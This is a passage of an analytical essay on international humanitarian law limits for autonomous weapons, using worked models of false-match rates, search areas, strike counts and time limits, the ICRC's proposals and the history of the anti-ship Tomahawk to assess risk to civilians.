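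The result depends mainly on the rate of false matches, which depends on how distinctive the target class is. The table compares different classes using the same 10 targets, 1,000 civilian vehicles and 95% recognition rate. The false-match rates are assumptions.

| Target class | False-match rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility trucks used by soldiers | 20% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
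| Armoured vehicles | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Air-defence vehicles with an active radar | 0.05% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

The rate for trucks is high because perhaps one civilian vehicle in five is a truck of a similar shape. The software would not be malfunctioning when it matched these trucks.

A commander can also make the profile stricter. If the munitions strike only armoured vehicles that have hot engines and are moving in a column, they will miss parked tanks and might find only half of the targets they would otherwise have found, but the false match rate might fall to 0.05%. That would give 4.75 correct matches and 0.5 false ones, or about 90% correct. With 50 civilian vehicles on the road instead of 1,000, 95% of the original profile's matches would be correct.

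Sari finds that states describe in different terms how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, so a match that is right 49% of the time would fail if the commander had no other information. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation". Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A commander would still need to know roughly what share of matches are correct to apply any of these standards.

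That share is hard to know for a real weapon. The ICRC bases its argument on how sensors and profiles work, without measured error rates, and Sari's descriptions of the Harpy and the SPICE-250 rely largely on manufacturers' claims. A figure from a test range would not establish the share in battle either. The ICRC considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking and enemy countermeasures. If a false-match rate of 1% in trials rose to 3% in battle, the munitions in the example would match 30 civilian vehicles, and fewer than a quarter of all matches would be correct.

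The average can also hide a pattern. The 10 false matches might be scattered at random, or they might all be the same model of bus, which the software mistakes for a troop carrier every time. If they are all that bus, the average would not predict the risk on a road where it runs every ten minutes. But a commander who knows about this weakness can change the profile or keep the munitions away from the bus route.

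Decoys affect the numbers differently. Suppose the enemy puts out 20 dummy tanks that match the profile as often as real ones. They add 19 matches, so only 9.5 of the 38.5 matches are now real armour. Of the six munitions, about three hit dummies, and the other three are split almost evenly between armour and civilian vehicles. The dummies therefore halve both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage. The enemy could make civilian harm much worse by placing the dummies beside inhabited houses, where a strike that would only waste a munition in an empty field may kill a family.

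### Objections to the limit

Many fighters don't have tanks, and an armed group that moves around in pickup trucks would be almost entirely outside the limit. So would a regular army's supply trucks if they were ordinary commercial models. Autonomous weapons would then be useful mainly against well-equipped armies. The enemy would also have another reason to use civilian vehicles, which would put civilians on the road in more danger.

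Supporters of the limit can reply that it would not protect these fighters from attack. A drone operator who sees armed men getting into a pickup can still choose that pickup and strike it. The limit only stops the commander from sending out a weapon to look for pickups in general, which could be dangerous, judging by the figures for trucks. The reply is weaker when the enemy is jamming the link to the drone, and supporters have to accept that some lawful targets will then get away.

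Some would rather leave the choice of target type to the commander. On a desert road that has been closed to civilians for weeks, where every truck belongs to the enemy's supply column, the risk of striking a civilian truck may be tiny. Existing law might well permit the attack, but the limit would forbid it. The United States has resisted fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), and cases like this make that resistance reasonable. The strongest argument against an exception for such cases is that it depends on the commander's information. If a few families start using the road again and nobody notices, a target profile limited to tanks still gives them some protection, while one that includes trucks gives them none.

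It can also be unclear what counts as a military objective by nature. Article 52 does not define the term, and the ICRC explains it mainly through examples such as weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. A pickup with a mounted heavy machine gun might count as a weapon system, or it might be a civilian vehicle that is a military objective only by use. A radar might serve both the air force and civilian airliners. An armoured ambulance, which has special protection under the law, may have the same hull as a troop carrier.

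States could reduce these disputes by agreeing on a list of permitted classes. A list would settle whether the pickup counts, but not whether the munitions can recognize it. An unarmed army lorry, for example, may well be military by nature and have a stable status, but if the army bought a commercial model, the target profile will also match many civilian lorries. The ICRC says only that military objectives by nature are typically easier to distinguish, so a list would have to leave out the exceptions. To protect civilians, it would make sense to ask of each class both how stable its status is and how easily a sensor can distinguish it.

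A tank does not always remain a lawful target either. Its crew may have abandoned it after it was damaged beyond repair, in which case destroying it may offer no military advantage and so fail the second condition of Article 52(2). The commander's own side may have captured it. It may be a war memorial in a town square. A profile that requires a hot engine or movement would exclude the wreck and the memorial, but not a captured tank driven by friendly soldiers. The ICRC's concern about surrender also applies to tank crews, because a munition that can identify a tank may not detect a signal of surrender, such as a white cloth hung from the hatch.

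The ICRC says the risk of a change in status is significantly lower for targets such as tanks than for other targets, not that it is zero. This seems right for most tanks over a couple of hours, since they are much less likely to be abandoned or change hands in that time than trucks are to drop off their passengers. But a commander can't tell from a target's stable status who is standing nearby.

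## Limits on area, number of strikes and civilian presence

A munition that hits a tank may also harm people nearby. Who those people are depends on where the commander has allowed the munitions to fly and who travels through that area while they are searching. A commander can reduce the danger by setting a smaller area, allowing fewer strikes, or using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The ICRC wants states to require all three.

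### Where a weapon searches, strikes and does damage

An area limit can refer to three areas. The search area is the ground the sensors examine for a match. The strike area is the ground where a warhead may land. The effects area is wherever the strikes may harm people or damage objects, and it always extends beyond the strike area.

The commander in the running example has set one 10 km by 10 km box for both searching and striking. But a munition that selects a vehicle just inside the edge might need 20 seconds to dive. At 30 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 170 metres in that time and could leave the box and enter a village. The munition's estimate of its own position may also be slightly off, or far off if the enemy jams satellite navigation, and fragments fly some way from the point of impact.

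The commander could leave a margin inside the edge of the box. If a 300-metre margin were enough, the munitions could select targets only in an inner square of 9.4 km by 9.4 km, which is 88% of the box. The same margin would leave only 49% of a 2 km by 2 km box, so small boxes are practical only with weapons that navigate and strike accurately.

No margin can contain indirect harm. If a strike beside the road cuts a power line, the water pumps may stop in a town far outside the box. The ICRC holds that a proportionality assessment must include all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however distant or delayed. The commander therefore has to know who is inside the box and which things in it people elsewhere depend on.

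The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, says that states should limit the weapons' geographical scope and keep them within "a defined perimeter". It does not specify which of the three areas the perimeter encloses or how large it may be, so a line around an entire province would also qualify. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's session in late summer 2026, the ICRC confirmed that the proposed measures set no maximum area.

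### Fixed boxes and moving zones

A commander can study a fixed area before launch, warn the people who live there, and perhaps put up barriers. This is harder when the area moves. The Phalanx gun defends the water and air around its ship wherever the ship goes, and active protection systems shoot down rockets approaching the tanks that carry them.

The zone's movement matters little far out at sea, where one stretch of water is much like the next. On land, a small moving zone can cover a lot of ground. Suppose a convoy drives at 40 km/h with a weapon that may strike anything matching its target profile within one kilometre. The zone covers about 3 km² at any moment, but in two hours it sweeps about 163 km², more than the commander's entire box. Whoever authorizes the weapon would have to know who lives along 80 km of road, so a limit on the size of a moving zone also needs a limit on its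 route.

The environment in which a weapon operates matters at least as much as the size of the area. CNA (2018), a US research organization, names underwater operations and air defence as settings where forces will rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them. But fishing grounds, shipping lanes and the approaches to ports are busy. States recognized this as early as 1907, when they restricted automatic contact mines at sea and prohibited laying them off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping.

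In cities, soldiers and civilians are often in the same streets, and damage to infrastructure can affect many more people than the explosion does. In their joint study, the ICRC and SIPRI (2020) conclude that users cannot rely on planning assumptions alone to foresee the effects of an attack where civilians are concentrated. Users would need tighter limits on space and time to compensate, as well as real-time supervision throughout the operation.

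### How many civilian vehicles pass through the box

The following calculation illustrates how area and time work together. The traffic figures are invented.

Suppose there are *d* civilian vehicles per square kilometre, all travelling in straight lines at speed *v* but in random directions. A box of area *A* then contains *dA* of them at any moment. Others drive in while the munitions are searching. With random directions, *dv*/π vehicles per hour enter across each kilometre of the boundary, so *dvPT*/π enter across a perimeter *P* during a period *T*. The expected number of different civilian vehicles that are ever inside the box is the sum of the two:

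*N* = *d*(*A* + *vPT*/π)

With 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre travelling at 30 km/h, the commander's box contains 50 vehicles at launch. Vehicles take an average of about 16 minutes to cross the box, and another 382 enter during the two hours, for a total of 432. Even a perfect aerial photograph taken at launch would show fewer than one in eight of the vehicles that the munitions might encounter. For a 2 km by 2 km box and a 30-minute period, the total is 21.

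If the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 35% in the large box (1 − 0.999⁴³²) and about 2% in the small one. In the table's variations, the city has 50 vehicles per square kilometre travelling at 20 km/h, and the sea has one civilian vessel per 100 km² travelling at 25 km/h.

| Surroundings and size of box | Period | Civilian vehicles or vessels | Chance of at least one false match |
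|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, 10 km × 10 km | 2 hours | 432 | 35% |
| Countryside, 10 km × 10 km | 1 hour | 241 | 21% |
| Countryside, 7.1 km × 7.1 km | 2 hours | 295 | 26% |
| Countryside, 2 km × 2 km | 30 minutes | 21 | 2% |
| City, 2 km × 2 km | 30 minutes | 1,473 | 77% |
| Open sea, 10 km × 10 km | 2 hours | 7 | 0.7% |

Halving the time in the large box cuts the number of vehicles by about 44%, while halving the area cuts it by only about 32%. Most of the vehicles drive in after launch, and the number of arrivals is proportional to both the time and the perimeter of the box. Halving the area of a square shortens its perimeter by only 29%. If the munitions searched this box for less than about 38 minutes, halving the area would reduce the number of vehicles more than halving the time, because those already inside at launch would make up a larger share of the total.

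The small box in the city exposes more than three times as many vehicles as the large box in the countryside, in a quarter of the time. A single maximum area for all surroundings would therefore be either far too large for cities or needlessly small for the open sea. The treaty's drafters had good reason to leave out a number, but without one commanders have no fixed point of comparison.

The model is crude. Real vehicles follow roads, so a box crossed by a motorway would have much more traffic than the formula predicts, and a box between two roads might have almost none. Traffic also changes with the time of day and the fighting. People may stay at home, or a whole village may leave at once. The formula counts a car that drives out and comes back as two cars, and it leaves out people on foot.

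The calculation also assumes that the munitions examine every vehicle exactly once. In practice they would miss some and look at others repeatedly, giving the software several chances to make a mistake. They might also use all their warheads on tanks in the first 20 minutes and pose no danger to later traffic. The percentages in the table cover only mistaken identity, not civilians who die because they are next to a real tank.

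The software's error rate is the same in every row of the table. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Limits on area and time help with predictability. A smaller area gives the munitions fewer opportunities to misidentify a target and leaves the commander less to find out before launch, but it doesn't make the munitions any better at recognizing a tank.

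### What a limit on strikes adds

A limit on the number of strikes puts an upper bound on the direct harm a weapon can do, whereas limits on area and time do not by themselves restrict how often it may strike. If no single strike could kill more than ten civilians, a limit of six strikes would allow at most 60 civilian deaths, and a limit of two at most 20. The bound holds even if the commander has badly misjudged the traffic or the software.

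A limit on the number of strikes is most useful when errors repeat. The 35% in the table is based on the assumption that false matches are independent, in which case the munitions would make more than two in only about 1% of launches. But suppose that one model of bus makes up 2% of the traffic, and that there is a 5% chance that the software mistakes every bus of that model for a troop carrier. The average is still one false match per 1,000 vehicles (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), but the chance of any false match in a launch is now only about 5%. If the software does make this mistake, about nine buses match the profile, and six munitions could destroy six of them. With a limit of two strikes, they could destroy at most two before a person had to look at what had happened.

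A loitering munition that destroys itself can strike only once, so the commander limits the number of strikes by choosing how many to launch. A gun, or a drone that drops several bombs, needs a counter in its software. The rule would also have to define what counts as one strike. The ICRC treats several shots fired at one object at the same time as a single attack. This makes sense for a gun that fires in bursts, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much explosive lands near the target.

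Strike limits are poorly suited to missile defence. If eight missiles are approaching a ship and its gun must stop after six, the crew may die, and an enemy who knows the limit can exhaust it with cheap decoys. At the expert group, Singapore objected to constant human control because incoming threats may arrive within seconds. Having to obtain new permission after a fixed number of shots would raise the same problem. A much higher limit could be reasonable for a weapon that fires only at missiles over open water.

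The GGE on LAWS included the number of engagements among the limits in its December 2025 draft, but the chair's suggestions at the late-summer session did not include the phrase. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC argued that the phrase gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and does not duplicate the other limits. The bus example supports this, since neither the size of the box nor the two-hour limit would prevent the third strike.

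### Many weapons in one area

The ICRC's position paper words this limit in two ways. One passage would limit the number of strikes "in a single operation", and another would limit the number of engagements the weapon system can undertake. The difference matters when there are many weapons. A limit of one strike per weapon would not restrict loitering munitions, because each can strike only once.

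Suppose five commanders each launch six munitions into the same box during the same two hours. Each may have made a careful assessment, but together they have authorized 30 strikes. If the five groups of munitions made mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false match would rise from 35% for one group to about 88% for all five. If the munitions all used the same software, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and 30 of them could destroy nine buses, which six could not.

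The obvious remedy is a single limit on the number of strikes by all weapons in a given area and period. Someone senior to the five commanders would have to set the total and divide it among them, for example by allowing each two strikes. If the total is divided before launch, the munitions don't need to communicate with each other, but some permitted strikes may go unused because one commander finds no targets while another runs out of strikes. Allied forces that share an area would also have to agree on the total.

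The definition of a weapon system makes this harder. The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS describes one as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and technological components. Thirty munitions that share data and divide up the targets could therefore count as one system with one limit, while 30 that don't coordinate would be separate systems, each with its own limit. A force could then get more strikes by coordinating its weapons less, which would probably increase the danger to civilians, since several munitions might attack the same vehicle. The ICRC, however, also worries about close coordination, because it thinks that nobody can know with certainty how a complex swarm will behave and that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A limit on strikes per area would at least apply equally to coordinated and uncoordinated munitions.

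The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for a numerical limit. It bans cluster munitions, which scatter small explosive submunitions over a wide area. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The ICRC cites this as an example of states limiting the scope of an attack to avoid indiscriminate area effects.

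The example is relevant because the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes some munitions that use sensors in this way. States accepted them on condition that they were few, engaged individual objects and did not remain dangerous afterwards. Opponents of strict new rules can also cite this precedent, because states considered munitions that automatically find a single target preferable to weapons that scatter explosives without looking for one.

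The convention also shows that a limit per weapon achieves little by itself. It restricts the number of submunitions in each munition but not the total that may fall on a village. A battery can deliver 40 submunitions by firing 20 shells with two in each, and every shell is within the limit.

### Using the weapons only where there are no civilians

The ICRC's strictest restriction on the surroundings would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would not remove what Article 36 (2019) calls the "window of uncertainty" about a strike's effects, but the uncertainty would matter much less. The ICRC and SIPRI add that, under this restriction, a commander can more reasonably trust that the assumptions made at launch will remain valid.

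Some opponents of a ban start from the same observation. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* argues that these weapons cannot violate the principle of distinction where there are no civilians or civilian objects, giving the examples of a desert and a warship far from commercial routes. This is nearly right, though surrendering and wounded soldiers are also protected from attack. The argument supports allowing the weapons in such places but does not settle whether states should allow them elsewhere.

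According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers and other measures keep them out. But a requirement that no civilians or civilian objects be present would be much harder to meet for an attacker searching for enemy armour on land, because farmhouses, footbridges and parked cars are all civilian objects unless they have become military objectives. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out a village whose inhabitants left months ago. It would make more sense to ask whether the strikes could affect people or the things they need to survive, but that would replace the requirement of absence with a test of the strikes' effects.

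Civilians would also have to stay away for the whole operation. Under the traffic model above, a commander who wanted a 95% chance that no civilian vehicle would be in the box at any point during the two hours would need a density of about one vehicle per 17,000 km², almost the area of Kuwait. For the 2 km by 2 km box and 30 minutes, one vehicle per 800 km² would be sparse enough. Few inhabited places are this empty by chance, so someone usually has to keep civilians out.

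In the model, closing the roads would stop the 382 arrivals, so only the 50 vehicles already inside would have to leave. But an army can close roads and put up fences only on ground it controls, so these measures suit a weapon that guards a base or a defensive line. The commander of the loitering munitions is searching for armour on ground the enemy may hold, and can at best broadcast a warning and watch from the air to see whether people obey it.

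The main objection is therefore that few battlefields meet the condition. A tank crew in a town could not switch on a system that automatically destroys incoming rockets, even if the debris would endanger civilians less than a hit on the tank. The condition is also stricter than existing law, which permits some expected civilian harm if it is not excessive. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) draws on existing practice to identify ways in which autonomy might reduce civilian casualties. A more accurate weapon can only spare civilians who are close enough to be hit, so a rule that keeps it away from them gives up this benefit. The rule might also lead an enemy to stay among civilians more often.

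As with the limit on target types, supporters can answer that a soldier could still choose a particular tank in the town and attack it with another weapon. That option does not help a crew under rocket fire, so there seems to be a strong case for exempting systems that fire only at incoming rockets.

The ICRC kept the condition in the March 2026 edition of its position paper as part of the treaty it wants. But when it asked the expert group in August 2026 to add provisions to the draft, the condition was not among them. In the December draft's weaker wording, the perimeter and the restriction to military objects serve to "minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians".

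Older treaties offer a intermediate approach, with limits that depend on concentrations of civilians rather than the complete absence of civilians. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits air-delivered incendiary attacks on a military objective within a concentration of civilians. Attacks with other incendiary weapons are lawful only if the objective is clearly separated from the concentration and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to limit the effects to the objective. A concentration can be temporary, such as a column of refugees. An equivalent rule for autonomous weapons would prohibit the commander from using them to search a town. It would also apply to the box if families began to leave a village together, but not if there were only a single car on an otherwise empty road.

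The 1996 protocol on mines is also stricter in populated areas. It restricts booby traps there and extends to mines the ban on treating several separate military objectives in a town as one. The ICRC points out that states had limited landmines in 1980 and tightened the limits in 1996. Most states then decided that these limits were not enough for mines triggered by a person, and banned those mines in 1997. They kept anti-vehicle mines under restrictions, even though a driver can enter an unmarked minefield as easily as someone on foot.

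## Limits on duration and the rate at which facts change

The commander in the running example has limited the munitions to two hours from launch. That limit does not account for how old the commander's information already was at launch, and a shorter flight would not make it newer. A time limit is only useful if it reflects how long the facts behind the authorization are likely to stay true, which varies greatly from one fact to another.

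### Four clocks

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs the road at 08:00. The commander studies the pictures and decides on the attack at 09:30, and the munitions take off at 10:00. At 10:45 an officer checks the box over a video link, and at 11:15 a munition strikes a vehicle. By then the pictures are 3 hours 15 minutes old and the decision is 1 hour 45 minutes old. The munition has been active for 1 hour 15 minutes, and the last check was 30 minutes ago.

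The proposed limits on duration restrict the time since activation. A timer in the munition can easily measure this, but it does not measure how old the commander's information was at launch. A munition that flies for five minutes would comply with almost any time limit, even if the commander launched it based on pictures taken the day before.

In *From Eyes Above*, Mosier, a former US naval flight officer, writes that in a missile attack on a ship, the time since a sensor last detected the target matters most. Mosier lists thirteen steps in such an attack, from searching for the target to assessing the damage. Eight come before launch, so much of the delay may have built up by then.

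The time since the decision also matters, because the commander approved the attack for a purpose, such as stopping a counter-attack, that may since have lapsed. But deciding again does not update the information. If the commander had confirmed the order at 09:55 without seeing anything new, the pictures would still have dated from 08:00.

The last check seems the best point from which to measure elapsed time, but only for the facts it covered. At 10:45 the officer could see whether there were families on the road, but not whether the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire. Strictly speaking, time needs to be counted separately for each fact, from when someone last confirmed it. The ICRC requires up-to-date information but sets no maximum age for it.

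### Where a moving target may be

A target's position is the easiest of these facts to calculate. If a target moves at speed *v* in an unknown direction, after time *t* it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². A ship at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, which gives an area of about 707 square nautical miles. Doubling the time quadruples the area. If the first report of the position could be wrong by up to *e*, the area is π(*e* + *vt*)².

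The tanks in the running example might drive at 30 km/h. In the two hours between the pictures and the launch, a tank could travel 60 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle more than 100 times the size of the box. The pictures are therefore weak evidence that there are still any tanks in the box. The commander doesn't need to know where each tank is, because the munitions will search for them, but if the tanks have gone, the only vehicles left to trigger a strike may be civilian ones.

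### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982. The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* gives its speed as 880 km/h and its range as 460 km, so a flight to maximum range took about half an hour. The firing ship could not detect targets that far away, so it relied on reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders.

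The Navy's earlier Harpoon missile had a range of about 60 miles and, as Holland explains in *Outlaw Shark*, relied on arriving before its target had moved far. The Tomahawk flew for too long to do that, so engineers gave it a search pattern modelled on how American scout bombers had searched at the Battle of Midway. In a test in December 1976, a Tomahawk with no link to a controller flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then another 173 in its search pattern before it found the ship.

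The information was also old before launch. The Naval Submarine League describes an early exercise in which the data arrived so late that it was useful only for analysis afterwards. In the experiment that followed, Outlaw Shark, a submarine received data as little as six minutes after detection. In regular service the delay was usually less than an hour, compared with several hours in the early 1970s, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog post that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman's work.

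The table shows what such delays mean for a ship that can make 30 knots, if its first reported position was exact. The eight-minute flight time is roughly what a missile as fast as the Tomahawk would need to cover Harpoon's range.

| Age of the report at launch | Flight time | Distance the ship may have moved | Area it may be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes | 4 nautical miles | 50 square nautical miles |
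| None | 30 minutes | 15 | 707 |
| 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 | 1,018 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 | 6,362 |
| 3 hours | 30 minutes | 105 | 34,636 |

The missile flies for half an hour in each of the last three rows, but the area grows 34-fold. A limit on flight time would treat all three launches alike.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the search area as the area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. If the Navy had counted only from launch, an hour-old report of the ship's position would have made the true area nine times as large as the one the missile searched. Work also notes that the missile was never used in combat, so nobody knows how often it would have found the right ship.

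Searching a larger area also exposes more neutral ships to the missile. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), Commander Cuccias asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, since the Navy could not see the target or know what friendly or neutral ships were nearby. He proposed sending an unmanned aircraft to find and identify the target before anyone fired. The blog Naval Gazing describes, without giving a source, a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 missiles hit the intended target 17 times, other enemy ships 53 times and neutral ships eight times. The remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. If the figures are right, about one in ten hits was on a neutral ship.

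Outdated information made the missile less useful, but the end of the Cold War probably determined when the Navy withdrew it. A later history from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short career to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and to the distance a fast ship could cover while a subsonic missile was on its way. The Navy kept the missile for about a decade despite these problems, and withdrew it only after the Soviet navy, its main target, had ceased to be a threat. CSIS, a US think tank, dates the missile's removal from warships to 1994, and the Navy later converted the missiles to other versions.

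In *Expand the Navy’s Over-the Horizon Targeting Solutions*, Mosier considers targeting beyond the horizon a still largely unresolved problem for the US Navy. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target by satellite during flight, and one version has a seeker for moving ships. Such updates reduce the time between the last check on the target and the strike without shortening the flight, but they require a working satellite link.

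### How long the other facts last

A ship has a top speed, so anyone can work out how far it may have gone. Most of the other facts behind an authorization have no such limit on how fast they can change. The times in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| What the commander relied on | What could change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| No civilians are near the target | A car comes round the bend | Seconds |
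| The truck is carrying soldiers | The soldiers get out | About a minute |
| The farmhouse by the road is empty | A family returns | Minutes, perhaps after months |
| None of the commander's own troops are in the box | The front line moves | Under an hour, perhaps after weeks |
| Destroying the tanks would stop a counter-attack | The enemy calls it off | As soon as the order goes out |
| There is no ceasefire | An agreement takes effect | Often at an announced time |

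The average rate of change is a poor guide for some of these facts. A front line that has not moved for months can collapse in an afternoon, and a commander who relies on the average will then be far too confident that the line has held.

Changes in a target's military value are easy to overlook because they may not be visible in the authorized area. Suppose the commander accepted some risk to a nearby farm because the tanks were about to break through. If the tanks run out of fuel an hour later and cannot reach the battle, the same risk may be excessive. The munition's sensors could not detect this change, although headquarters might know of it at once.

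The munition also cannot detect a ceasefire. A strike ten minutes after one takes effect could restart the fighting, even if the same strike would have been lawful and useful just before the ceasefire.

### From lifetimes to a time limit

A simple model shows how these lifetimes would determine a time limit. Suppose an authorization rests on several facts, each of which can fail at any moment with a constant probability per hour, independently of the others. Add up these hourly rates and call the total *h*. The probability that every fact still holds after *T* hours is then e^(−*hT*). If the commander will accept a risk *r* that at least one has failed, the longest permissible duration is

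*T* = −ln(1 − *r*)/*h*

If three facts have average lifetimes of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, their rates are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per hour, which add up to an *h* of 0.111. With a tolerated risk of 5%, the limit is 0.0513/0.111 = 0.46 hours, or about 28 minutes. Over the commander's two hours, the risk would be about 20%. The lifetimes are invented, and so is the 5%, since neither the law nor the ICRC sets a figure for tolerated risk.

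The fact with the shortest life largely determines the time limit. If the commander no longer had to rely on the 10-hour fact, the limit would rise from 28 minutes to about 4.7 hours. Removing the 1,000-hour fact instead would add only 15 seconds. Intelligence officers who want to make a longer operation safe should therefore concentrate on the fact likely to change first, even if a change in another would be more dramatic.

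Limits on time, area and targets also support each other. A commander who strikes only tanks does not have to rely on a truck still carrying soldiers, and one who has closed the road relies less on chance to keep traffic away. Each measure either removes the need to rely on a short-lived fact or makes that fact last longer, so the munitions can search for longer at the same risk.

The 28 minutes run from the moment someone last confirmed the facts. If the commander confirmed all three facts 20 minutes before launch, less than eight minutes remain at launch. If the last confirmation came from pictures taken at 08:00, the time would have run out before 08:30, long before the munitions took off at 10:00.

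A failed fact does not always lead to an unlawful strike. The family may return to a farmhouse that no munition comes near. The 20% is also the risk at the end of the two hours. A strike is equally likely at any moment in that period, so the average chance that a fact has failed before the strike is about 10%.

### Clusters and deliberate changes

In the model, the facts fail independently of each other, which is often untrue in practice. If the front line collapses, civilians may flee along the road and the tanks may change direction, all within an hour. This hardly affects the time limit, which would rise from 28 to 31 minutes if the two longer-lived facts failed only when the 10-hour fact did. But when a failure came, the commander would be wrong about several things at once, and the consequences could be worse.

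Failures cluster in time, which matters much more. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes "self-exciting" models, in which each attack makes another more likely for a while. Researchers have fitted such a model to the daily death tolls in Fallujah, Iraq, from March 2003 to the end of 2007. Another study of terrorist attacks, in Indonesia between 1994 and 2007, confirmed that the risk rises for a short time after an attack.

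*Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013), which includes data on civilian casualties in Iraq, treats the clustering as well established but its mechanism as not fully understood. One violent event may set off others, which would keep the danger high for some time, or the underlying level of danger may fluctuate for other reasons and drop again quickly. A commander who sees one sudden change therefore can't easily tell how long to wait before trusting the situation again.

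These studies count attacks and deaths, not returning families or cancelled counter-attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about the facts behind an authorization. But if those facts also change in bursts, an average lifetime can mislead badly. Suppose the fact that lasts 10 hours on average fails only during heavy fighting, which takes up a tenth of the time. It then fails about once an hour during the fighting, and the limit drops to about three minutes. In quiet periods the limit is 4.7 hours. The 28-minute limit calculated from the average would be about nine times too long during heavy fighting and ten times too short in quiet periods. Commanders usually send out munitions to hunt for armour when armour is on the move, so the three-minute limit is more likely to be relevant.

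Enemies also change the facts on purpose. Work recalls that the United States developed a loitering munition called LOCAAS after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers whose crews fired and then quickly drove away. An enemy who hears munitions overhead may park the tanks beside inhabited houses or transfer soldiers to civilian cars. Launching the munitions would then cause the failure rate to jump, and nobody could see this in records from earlier days. If the enemy knows that the munitions always stop after 28 minutes, it can also keep the tanks under cover until that time has passed.

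The attacker's strikes also change the facts, so an authorization for six strikes may be out of date after the first. Drivers may turn back after the first explosion, or people from the village may run to the burning vehicle to help. The 2019 review reports a larger reaction in Northern Ireland, where the Provisional IRA increased its activity much more after British security forces killed Catholic civilians than after they killed IRA members.

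Other changes happen at known times, so the commander does not need to estimate their probability. If a market opens or a ceasefire begins at noon, the munitions have to stop before noon, however recently they were launched.

### Minutes, context or events

A time limit can be a fixed number of minutes, a period the commander chooses for each attack, or an instruction to stop when a specified event occurs.

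A fixed time limit is the easiest to enforce. Engineers can build it into a timer, as they already do for some mines, and the timer will work even when the enemy jams every communications link. An investigator can later check whether the commander exceeded the limit. A fixed limit also protects civilians from a commander who is too optimistic or too rushed to think about duration.

However, no single time limit would suit all weapons, just as no single maximum area would. Work describes the CAPTOR, a US mine from 1979 that sat on the deep sea floor, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects nearby, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. A 28-minute limit would have made the CAPTOR useless while protecting almost nobody, yet it might be far too long for a weapon beside a busy road. Commanders might also treat a high limit as an allowance.

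The United States lets the permitted period depend on the context. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires measures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or obtain further input from the operator. The original 2012 directive applied this requirement only to time, as Paul Scharre points out in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023).

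This approach can suit both the deep sea and the busy road. But the rule only requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intends, and does not by itself prevent the commander from intending limits that are too broad. A commander who wants the munitions to search for six hours complies as long as they stop on time. Supporters can reply that existing law still binds the commander, and that someone at the scene knows more about the road than a treaty negotiator. Work, who opposes mandatory real-time supervision, also accepts that weapons must stay within authorized limits of time and space.

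Commanders and ministries have sometimes set strict limits without a treaty. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles, somewhat more than the box in the running example. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link could have reduced that risk, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. This is good evidence that an armed force can restrain itself, though it doesn't show that every force would, or that the same force would while losing a war.

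An instruction to stop after a particular event ties the authorization most closely to the facts. The authorization could end when friendly troops cross a certain road, when a ceasefire begins or when a munition detects people near its target. In principle this makes the best use of the munitions, since they can keep searching for as long as the facts hold. But someone or something has to detect the event, and the information has to reach the munition. The munition might detect people by itself, but news of a sudden ceasefire could reach it only over a link that the enemy may be jamming. Some changes, such as the loss of a strike's military value, may also not happen at a clear moment.

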